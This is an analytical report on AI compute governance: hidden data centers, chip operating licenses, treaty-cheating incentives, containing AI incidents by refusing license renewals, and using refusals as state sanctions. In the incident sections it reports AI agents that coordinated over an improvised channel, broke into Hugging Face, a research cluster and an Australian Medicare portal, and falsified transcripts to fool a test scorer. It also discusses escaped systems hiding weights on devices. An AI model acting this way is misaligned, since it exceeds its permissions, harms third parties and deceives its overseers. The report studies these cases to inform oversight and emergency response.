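Satellites would help find the largest sites. A data center with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs a cooling plant that looks too big for its building. A site a tenth that size has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one a hundredth the size fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. They caution that this number rests on one public analysis, by Joshua Clymer, whose software found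 every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site might conceal one several times larger than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Adding a license mechanism to older chips would take time and require access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers would need one to two years to develop a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips, and about another year to produce and install the hardware. Someone would first have to find the chips, so those in secret data centers would be the least likely to get the upgrade.

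New chips could also come from outside the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier chips today or for some years to come. But a country outside the agreement could openly make chips with no license mechanism, and the members would have to stop it by cutting off the machines and materials it needed or by persuading it to join.

### What could a hidden cluster train?

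An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. Real training runs lose much of that to waiting for data and for other chips, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would then perform:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second

At that speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. The table gives the times for other cluster sizes and training runs on the same assumptions.

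| Hidden cluster | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A model produced by 290 days of secret work now seems less likely to be well behind the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Some of these set new standards of performance, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A cluster at the limit of what satellites can reliably find could therefore have trained most of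 that year's Claude models in less than ten months each.

The disclosure also affects where governments should set the threshold. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid only runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so they would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers start at 10<sup>25</sup>, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous runs, but smaller clusters can exceed it. At 10<sup>25</sup>, a site with 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in 290 days while drawing about 1 MW.

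People already disagree about whether this would make a pause unworkable. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>, and guessed that one of them took about three times as much. If the dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need years rather than months to train one.

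The 290-day figure also omits several factors. A secret project might lack the methods, data and staff that make Anthropic efficient, and it would probably need computing for experiments as well as the final run. But a project that began with a stolen or freely downloadable model could skip most of the work. The draft treaty sets a lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, on further training of an existing model. A thousand H100s would reach it in about three days, and even the 16 that anyone could keep without monitoring would reach it in six months.

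A hidden cluster becomes more useful and easier to conceal as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds, 10,000 H100s could do in about 96 days what used to take 290, or 3,300 H100s could do it in 290 days at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. Developers are also getting better at training one model across distant sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that matched ordinary results with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. A government could then split its hidden cluster among ten buildings that each looked like an ordinary business. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, but chip licenses could not enforce that restriction.

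### Would governments keep their word?

A government that could cheat might still choose not to. Aarne and Petrie analyze the choice as a game between two rival powers that have already agreed to restrict AI. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. When one side catches the other cheating, both abandon the restrictions and race. The model uses four quantities:

- **U(C)** is what it is worth to a state if both sides keep to the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set this at 1.
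- **U(W)** is the worth of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, the state values winning twice as much as the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI or a destructive war. This outcome is worth 0.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, that is, to break the agreement. Quick detection keeps this near 0.5, and a long undetected head start raises it.

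Losing the race is also worth 0. A state that defects therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and the state wins, and cooperation holds if the expected gain is less than the 1 that the state already has:

U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1 plausible. The first two factors then multiply to 1.35, so cooperation holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. In other words, a state would have to put its chance of winning at about three in four before cheating paid. The result is sensitive to how much states want to win:

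| U(W) | P(doom) | Cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

If U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is 0.1, a head start that gave the cheater slightly better than even odds would be enough to break the agreement.

If a race is dangerous enough, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give the condition for this as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which is a mistake. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality above gives U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) < 1, and therefore:

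P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The two versions agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 0.33, not the published 0.67, so cooperation is safer than the published condition implies. When U(W) is 4, the correct threshold is 0.75. Under the published condition, cooperation would be safe once P(doom) passed 0.25, but a state sure of victory would still expect 4 × 0.75 = 3 from cheating at that point. The error doesn't affect the figure of 0.74, which comes from the main inequality.

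License refusal could lower or raise P(W|D). If it made hidden chips useless, a cheat would get less of a head start. But if one government found a way around the mechanism, its rivals' chips would remain off while its own trained. Aarne and Petrie make this point about hardware-based rules in general, and they worry most about a software flaw that would unlock huge numbers of chips at once. Under an agreement that relied only on inspections, the rivals could start racing as soon as they discovered the violation.

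Suppose a government secretly trains a model for 290 days on 10,000 H100s during a pause, using 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If its rival then restarts a million H100s, the rival could in principle perform the same number of operations in about three days. A small hidden cluster therefore gives a decisive lead only if its model is quickly useful, for example in speeding up further AI research, or if the rival is slow to notice or to restart.

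The model leaves out much that would affect a real decision. Aarne and Petrie point out that it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, although most governments would prefer defeat. Correcting this would make cheating more attractive, since a failed race would then have some value. The model also omits partial victories and small violations, such as refusing one inspection. It doesn't let a leading state use its advantage to slow down and make its AI safer, so the claim that a high enough P(doom) always prevents cheating is too strong.

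Another weakness is that each government would use its own estimates in the formula, so the agreement holds only if neither side's estimates favor cheating. A leadership that put P(doom) at 0.02 and U(W) at 2 would cheat if it thought its chance of winning was above 51 percent. In the example with a limit of 0.74, a state whose rival defects first can expect about 0.35 (1.35 × 0.26), far less than the 1 it gets from mutual cooperation. A government that suspects its rival of cheating therefore also has a reason to defect first, even if it would prefer that both cooperate.

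### What happens when a pause ends?

During a pause on training, existing chips would sit idle or do permitted work. When the pause ended, their owners could use them all for training at once. Researchers call this stored-up capacity a compute overhang. It could make AI development faster after the pause than before it, when developers had to wait for new data centers.

The overhang would grow if factories kept producing chips. If the world's AI computing power kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, there would be nine times as much at the end of a two-year pause. A developer that kept its share could then finish a training run in ten days that would have taken 90 before the pause, and any better methods discovered in the meantime would shorten it further. Governments could limit the buildup by capping chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include in their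 plan. Companies with idle chips might also buy fewer new ones, although a company that expected the pause to be short might stock up.

If the governments ended the pause by agreement, the issuer could renew the chips' licenses gradually, perhaps a tenth of them each month, and stop if the new models looked dangerous. Gradual renewal would help less if many chips had been running permitted inference during the pause, because their owners would already hold valid licenses and could switch to training without asking.

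A collapse of the agreement would be more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement based only on verification could unravel suddenly, since each side would still have many unrestricted chips to put into a race. Chips whose licenses had expired would stay off until someone signed new licenses or broke the mechanism, which might give governments time to negotiate. But the delay would also leave a government that had kept the agreement unable to respond to one that had broken it. Each government would therefore want its own way to restart its chips if the agreement failed, which it could also use to cheat while the agreement was in force.

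## Could non-renewal contain a dangerous AI incident?

Governments negotiating a pause can wait weeks for licenses to run out, but an AI system breaking into computers may do its damage in hours or days. Non-renewal therefore has to be compared with faster ways to contain an incident, such as stopping the software, suspending a cloud account or cutting a building's power. It is most useful when those measures fail because the people in charge refuse to act or nobody knows where the system is running. But two breaches by OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in the summer of 2026 suggest that people may not notice an incident until it is over.

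*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for an off-switch to work. People must recognize the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. Operating licenses help with the second condition, since an issuer can stop a chip without reaching it. They don't help people recognize the danger sooner, and mass non-renewal makes it harder to avoid creating a greater hazard.

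### What would refusal add to faster measures?

If the developer cooperates, refusing to renew licenses adds very little, because the developer can end the program within minutes, cancel the passwords it was using and lock away the model's weights, the learned numbers it needs to run. OpenAI did much of this after its agents broke into another company in July 2026. It stopped the tests, isolated the main model's weights and delayed some training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Refusing licenses could later help convince outsiders that the chips had stayed off.

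A developer that refuses to stop may be renting its chips from a cloud company, which can suspend its account. A government can also order the power cut to a site on its own territory. Refusing to renew licenses matters more if the developer owns its data center and generators, or works in a country whose government protects it. An issuer that knew which chips the developer used could refuse to renew the licenses for only those chips. It would need a mass refusal only if the developer could keep moving its work to other owners' chips.

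Someone might also copy the model to chips elsewhere, or the model might copy itself. If investigators know which chips hold the copy, the chips' owner can delete it or the cloud company can suspend the account. If they ignore a request to do so, refusing to renew the chips' licenses helps, but the file survives, and someone could move it before the licenses expire. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a short period after an escape when a system still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet set up backups elsewhere. A refusal might take effect within that period if licenses lasted a day. With 90-day licenses, half the affected chips would still be running after six weeks.

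Refusing renewals has its clearest advantage when nobody knows where the AI system is running, because hidden chips need new licenses too. But the issuer then can't tell which chips to refuse, so it has to refuse them all, and this works only if the system needs chips that require licenses. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers a shutdown relatively simple if the system is confined to data centers, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers. Gruetzemacher imagines a hostile system that hides its weights on people's devices and restarts when a program it left behind detects that the emergency measures are ending. A mass refusal might fail to stop such a system while disabling the chips that people were using to search for it.

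Even a complete stop would not undo what a system had already done. Stolen passwords would still work, and programs it had installed on ordinary computers would keep running.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how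 the test was scored.

The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the next day staff connected the agents to the attack.

Suppose every AI chip had needed an operating license and the issuer had stopped signing new ones on July 20. With one-day licenses, the last chip would have stopped on July 21, eight days after the attack ended. With 90-day licenses, the last would have stopped on October 18. OpenAI had already begun stopping the tests on July 19.

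Refusing renewals on July 16 could have prevented some harm. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on July 19. One-day licenses would have stopped the agents by July 17, while 90-day licenses would have stopped only 3 percent of chips by July 19. But Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the attackers were using a hosted model or one that anyone could download. The issuer would have had to stop every covered chip in the world over an intrusion that Hugging Face had already cleared from its systems.

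An OpenAI monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity earlier, on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If an issuer had refused to renew one-day licenses that day, every chip would have stopped 11 days before the attack. But the staff already had a quick way to stop the agents and did not recognize that they should use it, so they would hardly have asked for a mass refusal.

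### The June breach in Australia

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show how slowly news of the breach reached the government. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

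OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

The table shows when the last chip would have stopped if an issuer had begun refusing renewals at various points in the two incidents. It assumes full coverage and no spare licenses.

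| Refusal begins when | Days since the breach began | Last chip stops, one-day licenses | Last chip stops, 90-day licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 7 | day 8 | day 97 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 11 | day 12 | day 101 |
| OpenAI has recorded the Medicare breach | 54 | day 55 | day 144 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 | day 84 | day 173 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the Medicare breach | 92 | day 93 | day 182 |

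The attack on Hugging Face was over by day 4, and the agent seems to have finished with Australia's Medicare portal in about an hour. The delay in reading OpenAI's email was by itself longer than a one-day license period. A shorter license period would have made no difference in the Australian case, and faster reporting would have helped mainly by letting the agency fix the flaw sooner. But both incidents were brief and did limited damage, so they are a poor guide to a danger that continues for months.

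### When would refusal be worth its cost?

A simple rule is to refuse renewal when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of stopping the chips:

p · e · H > C

- **p** is the probability that the danger is real.
- **H** is the harm it would do if nobody refused licenses.
- **e** is the share of that harm that refusal would still prevent. Harm that a faster measure would prevent anyway should not count.
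- **C** is the cost of stopping the chips, in the same units as H.

Delay lowers e, the share of expected harm that refusing renewals would prevent, because refusal can't prevent harm that has already happened. In this invented example, a flaw shared by many AI systems would do $600 billion of harm, spread evenly over 60 days and in proportion to the share of chips still running. The danger has a 20 percent probability of being real, so expected harm is $120 billion. A mass refusal would cost $30 billion, so it would prevent more expected harm than it costs if e is above 30/120, or 0.25.

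If the issuer stops renewing licenses on day d, chips with one-day licenses run for another half day on average, so e = (59.5 − d)/60. With 90-day licenses, the share of chips stopped rises steadily from zero on day d to (60 − d)/90 on day 60. The average share over that period is half the final share, which gives e = (60 − d)²/10,800.

| Refusal begins on | e, one-day licenses | Expected benefit | e, 90-day licenses | Expected benefit |
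|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.99 | $119 billion | 0.33 | $40 billion |
| Day 10 | 0.83 | $99 billion | 0.23 | $28 billion |
| Day 30 | 0.49 | $59 billion | 0.08 | $10 billion |
| Day 45 | 0.24 | $29 billion | 0.02 | $2.5 billion |

For refusal to be worthwhile, the issuer would have to decide within 44 days if licenses lasted one day, but within eight days if they lasted 90. If each owner held one spare 90-day license per chip, no chip would stop within the 60 days, so e would be zero from the start. Petrie recommends limiting the number of licenses per chip so that regulators can still stop chips in an emergency.

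The example uses the same cost for both license periods, which overstates the cost of the longer one, since a slower stop idles fewer chips. If the cost were exactly proportional to the computing lost, the license period would affect how much harm refusal prevented but not whether refusal passed the test. But people could move the dangerous work to chips that were still running, so 90-day licenses might prevent even less harm than the table shows.

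For an incident as short as the Hugging Face attack, the license period matters less than when the issuer decides to stop renewing. If the harm were spread over four days and the issuer acted after two, e would be 0.38 with one-day licenses and less than 0.01 with 90-day licenses. If the issuer acted after the fourth day, e would be zero with either license period.

### How costly would false alarms be?

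The rule can justify acting on weak evidence. In the example, it justifies an immediate refusal of one-day licenses if the danger has just over a 5 percent chance of being real. An issuer that acted on every alarm at that level would be wrong about 19 times in 20. The rule also treats each alarm separately, but repeated false alarms would encourage owners to collect spare licenses or buy chips without the mechanism, making the next refusal less effective.

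An issuer could limit the disruption by making the first refusal provisional. With the three-day allowance described earlier, chips would run for at least two and a half days after the last license. The issuer could stop signing licenses at the first serious alarm, investigate for two days and, if the alarm was false, resume before any continuously running chip had stopped. Only chips that lost power during the hold would be off. With 90-day licenses and no spares, a two-day hold would stop about 2 percent of chips.

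*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement inside a single AI project. Any staff member worried about an extreme and imminent risk could trigger a short halt, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people.

### Who would have the facts?

Two days might not be enough to work out what was happening. During the July attack, OpenAI had the agents' records but had not recognized their importance. Hugging Face detected the intrusion only after the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and even then could not tell who was behind it. An issuer would have had neither company's records. Its list would show which chips had licenses but not what they were running.

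The developer's records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to fool the test's automatic scorer. False records could mislead an emergency team too. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' published account, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

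Governments can choose the wrong response to an AI incident when they are unsure who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND Corporation exercises in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting alone. They wanted faster ways to identify the attacker and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

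Investigators may need AI chips to find out what happened. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. Commercial models had blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran a freely downloadable model on its own equipment. A mass non-renewal that included those chips would have slowed the search for the cause, so an issuer would need to decide in advance which investigators' chips to exempt.

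### What should start and end a refusal?

Somani, Friedman and colleagues reported in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that there is no agreed threshold for treating a loss of control over AI as an emergency. They recommend that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting such incidents, and that governments consider requiring developers to report them.

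OpenAI has since adopted a trigger for its own systems. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule suits a single test, because a needless pause does little harm. Applying it to a mass refusal would be reckless, because a needless refusal would do enormously more harm and half an hour is too short to check much.

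Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of emergency response, circuit breakers and deliberate escalation. Circuit breakers act automatically, as when stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. They suit accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. Deliberate escalation suits a hostile system. Each step needs higher approval and lasts until people have verified that the threat is gone. A mass refusal to renew licenses fits escalation better. Gruetzemacher places denying AI systems computing power in the middle of three levels of severity, below shutting down power grids, which would require extremely strong evidence.

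The decision rule suggests that an issuer should look for evidence from at least two independent sources, such as the developer and a victim, which would raise p. Evidence that the harm is continuing and that the system needs covered chips would raise e. The issuer should also know that faster measures have failed or can't reach the system. In the Medicare case, the harm had ended long before anyone outside OpenAI knew about it, so refusing to renew licenses would have failed this test however certain the facts were.

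Resuming renewals too early could bring the danger back. Gruetzemacher argues that people must remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or they will recreate the earlier conditions. OpenAI made this mistake on a small scale. In early July, its agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. Staff fixed the known flaw, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate, and the next day they began attacking outside systems. The staff making the repair had not understood that the agents were cooperating. Before restoring licenses, an issuer should therefore want a period without further incidents, an explanation of the cause and a test showing that the remedy works. It could then restart a small group of chips under close monitoring and wait before renewing the rest.

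### A danger shared by many developers

Mass non-renewal is easiest to justify when a danger is widespread and takes weeks to develop. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Stopping one company's software would not be enough, because others would be using the same method. A developer that ignored the warning could gain a lead over those that stopped, so even worried companies might hesitate to stop. Mass non-renewal would apply to all of them at once, including those with hidden chips, as long as the chips had the license mechanism.

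In such a case, whether chips stopped within weeks would matter more than whether they stopped within hours. If renewals ended when the riskiest training runs had 60 days left, 30-day licenses without spares would stop every covered chip a month before those runs could finish. With 90-day licenses, a third of the chips would still be running on day 60.

A mild version of this problem occurred in the summer of 2026. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. OpenAI warned that many other models, including freely available ones, would soon have similar abilities. It paused some of its own training at considerable cost, but the pause did not bind any competitor.

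Governments might take a well-supported warning of this kind seriously. China's president, Xi Jinping, called in April 2025 for AI early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But the first evidence might come from a single company, which could be mistaken or trying to slow its rivals. Other laboratories would need to replicate the finding, and sharing the details they need might also help someone misuse it.

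If an incident unfolded over weeks, giving a refusal to renew licenses time to help, less disruptive measures would also have time to work. Governments could ask the known developers to stop, inspect their largest sites and order cloud companies to suspend particular customers. Refusing renewals would add most to these measures when developers ignored the orders or governments could not find them. It would do much less to stop dangerous models that had already been trained, since they could run on far fewer chips than their training required, including chips with no license mechanism.

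## Would refusing licenses work as a sanction against a state?

An issuer could sanction a country by refusing to renew the operating licenses for its chips while renewing everyone else's. In a pause or an emergency, the only aim is to stop the chips, but a sanction usually succeeds only if the target government changes its conduct. Governments resist such pressure more often than they yield to it. They can also weaken it in advance by not buying chips that a foreign issuer could switch off.

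### Which chips belong to a state?

Each license names one chip, so in principle the issuer needs only a list of chips to refuse. To write it, the issuer would have to decide whether to link a chip to a country by its location, its owner or its user, which may be in different countries. A Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, and a foreign carmaker might have servers in China that only engineers in its home country use.

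US export controls already depend on more than location. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters to seek a license for advanced chips meant for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This left a gap for rented computing, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported concern that China could access Nvidia's best chips through data centers in Southeast Asia.

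A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses this by requiring exporters to get a license before shipping advanced chips to any data center that they know will give such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

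Both measures control shipments, not chips already running. The May guidance let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Under the November rule, a data center already serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." An issuer of operating licenses could also stop chips already in use.

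Refusing licenses would still be hard to aim at a single customer, because a data center's owner could move that customer's work to other chips. The issuer could threaten to refuse licenses for the whole site unless the owner dropped the customer, but it would need to know who the customers were. A January 2026 BIS rule already requires applicants for licenses to export Nvidia's H200 chips to list remote users with ties to eight named countries and territories, including China, Russia and Iran. Front companies could make such a list unreliable.

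Because chips move between countries, a sanction could also miss some chips and wrongly disable others. A chip smuggled from Singapore to China would keep working as long as someone in Singapore kept requesting its licenses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that disable themselves on entering an unauthorized area, which would prevent this if the location check were reliable. Conversely, a company that innocently bought used chips from the sanctioned country might find that they no longer worked.

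### What would make a government give in?

Researchers call the country that imposes a sanction the sender and the country it penalizes the target. A simple model of the target's choice uses four quantities:

- **S** is what the penalty would cost the target.
- **V** is what the target would lose by doing as the sender demands.
- **p** is the probability that the sender imposes the penalty if the target refuses.
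- **r** is the probability that the sender spares the target if it complies.

Refusing costs the target pS on average. Complying costs V, plus (1 − r)S for the chance that the sender penalizes it anyway. The target should therefore comply if:

(p + r − 1) · S > V

Suppose losing its chips would cost a country $40 billion, and meeting the sender's demand would cost it $25 billion. If refusing carries a 90% chance of losing the chips and complying carries a 90% chance of keeping them, complying reduces the country's expected loss of chips by $32 billion. That is more than the $25 billion the demand would cost, so the country should comply. If the chance of keeping the chips after complying drops to 60%, the reduction is only $20 billion and the country should refuse. Doubts about whether compliance will end the penalty therefore weaken the sender's threat as much as equal doubts about whether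 the sender will carry it out.

The target state's loss, S, depends on how much of its AI runs on chips that need an operating license and how quickly it could replace those chips. S is zero for chips that don't need a license.

Operating licenses have mixed effects on the credibility of a promise to lift the sanction. An issuer can end the penalty quickly by signing again, which makes the promise easier to keep than one that depends on rebuilding trade. But a government that complied would need new licenses the next week or month, and the issuer could use them to demand something else. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) describes a model in which this fear produces deadlock, because two countries that expect more conflicts each worry that a concession now will weaken them in the next dispute. An issuer that renewed weekly would remind the target of that danger every week.

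An unclear demand also lowers r. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to fit earlier limits, and in July it reversed course. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the reversal was a concession for access to rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. Rhodium Group distinguishes controls intended to hold back China's chip industry from controls intended for bargaining. If the target believes that a penalty is intended to hold back its industry, it has no reason to make concessions.

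The sender's own losses affect p, because a government may not carry out a threat that hurts its own companies. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) finds that sanctions usually cost the sender's economy very little. But the losses fall on particular industries, and companies can lose later sales if customers come to see them as unreliable. Refusing an operating license would be an extreme case, because the customer has already paid for the chip. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* advises against canceling existing contracts except in extreme situations. It cites the backlash from American companies and their European subsidiaries when the United States tried it over a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s.

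### How often do sanctions succeed?

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions cases from 1914 to 2000, which they divided into 204 episodes because some had several targets, goals or phases. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. An episode can therefore count as a success when the sender only partly achieved its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution.

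| Sender's goal | Successes | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratization | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, applied a stricter test to the 40 successes that the previous edition claimed in 115 cases. He counted a sanction as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after the sender threatened or imposed the sanction, and had no more credible reason for conceding. Only five of the 40 passed. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to military force, found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes or other cases that were not sanctions, and called three indeterminate.

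Rhodesia shows why the counts differ so much. Its white minority government gave up power in 1979 after 14 years of sanctions, and Hufbauer and colleagues still counted this as a success in 2007. Pape credits the guerrilla war, because the government had coped with sanctions for a decade before the guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more foreign arms. Pape's reading of this case is more convincing. But he re-examined only the claimed successes, so his recount could only lower the success rate. The two rates, 34 percent and roughly 4 percent, also cover different sets of cases, so they don't measure the same thing.

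Neither figure is a forecast for AI chips, but some of the patterns are discouraging for a state sanctioning a rival. Hufbauer reports that sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of episodes between countries with cordial relations and 18 percent between antagonists. They succeeded in 27 percent of episodes against autocracies and 47 percent against democracies. The United States has acted alone in 54 episodes since 1970 and succeeded in 11.

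A sender might refuse licenses to slow a rival's military AI rather than to win a concession. Pape would call this a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary a critical good to delay improvements in its forces. It could work even if the target never changed its policy. Its success would depend on how many chips it kept from the target and how soon the target replaced them, so the success rates for sanctions would be of little help in predicting it.

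### Could a threat achieve more than a cutoff?

A sanction hurts both sides, so a target that expects to give in eventually does better to give in before the penalty starts. Senders therefore end up imposing sanctions disproportionately on targets determined to resist. A success rate based only on imposed sanctions would miss the easier cases, where the target gave in to the threat.

Drezner tested this idea on 195 disputes in which the United States threatened or imposed economic penalties over trade, labor standards or the environment. These disputes suit the test because official procedures record threats that governments might otherwise keep secret. The United States won significant concessions in 90 of the 135 disputes that ended at the threat stage (67 percent), but in only 25 of the 60 in which it imposed a penalty (42 percent). Threats succeeded more often than penalties in all three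 fields. In labor disputes, 15 of 26 threats worked and none of the seven penalties did.

*Sanction threats* (Morgan, 2025) also concludes that sanctions look much more useful once researchers include threats. But *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) finds little empirical support for the bargaining model behind the argument. Even if the model is right, a sender could not expect to win two-thirds of its disputes by threatening more often. Threats succeed more often partly because weak or indifferent targets settle early, and a government defending its security or its rule is not weak or indifferent.

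If each chip held one spare 90-day license, an announced refusal to issue more would be a threat at first and a penalty only after 90 days. An agreement within that time would end the dispute before anyone lost service. The threat might also be more believable than one that requires a government to take a new step, because licenses expire unless the issuer acts. But the target could use the 90 days to finish urgent work, buy other chips or attack the license mechanism. Hufbauer recommends imposing sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure lets a government rally public opinion and adapt. One-day licenses would fit that advice better but would leave almost no time for talks.

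### When companies switched off what they had sold

The closest precedents are cases in which companies disabled or withdrew technology that foreign customers already had. These cases involved software and farm machines rather than AI chips, and none tested whether a government would yield to a clear demand. They are better evidence of who makes such decisions and how customers respond.

In August 2019 President Donald Trump signed an order freezing the assets of Venezuela's government and restricting dealings with it. Lawyers at Adobe, which makes Photoshop, read the order as covering designers and students too. In October the company told all its users in Venezuela that it would close their accounts, and gave them until October 28 to download their files. Adobe at first said it could not give refunds, then changed its mind. On the day of the deadline, it announced that the US government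 had given it permission to keep serving Venezuela.

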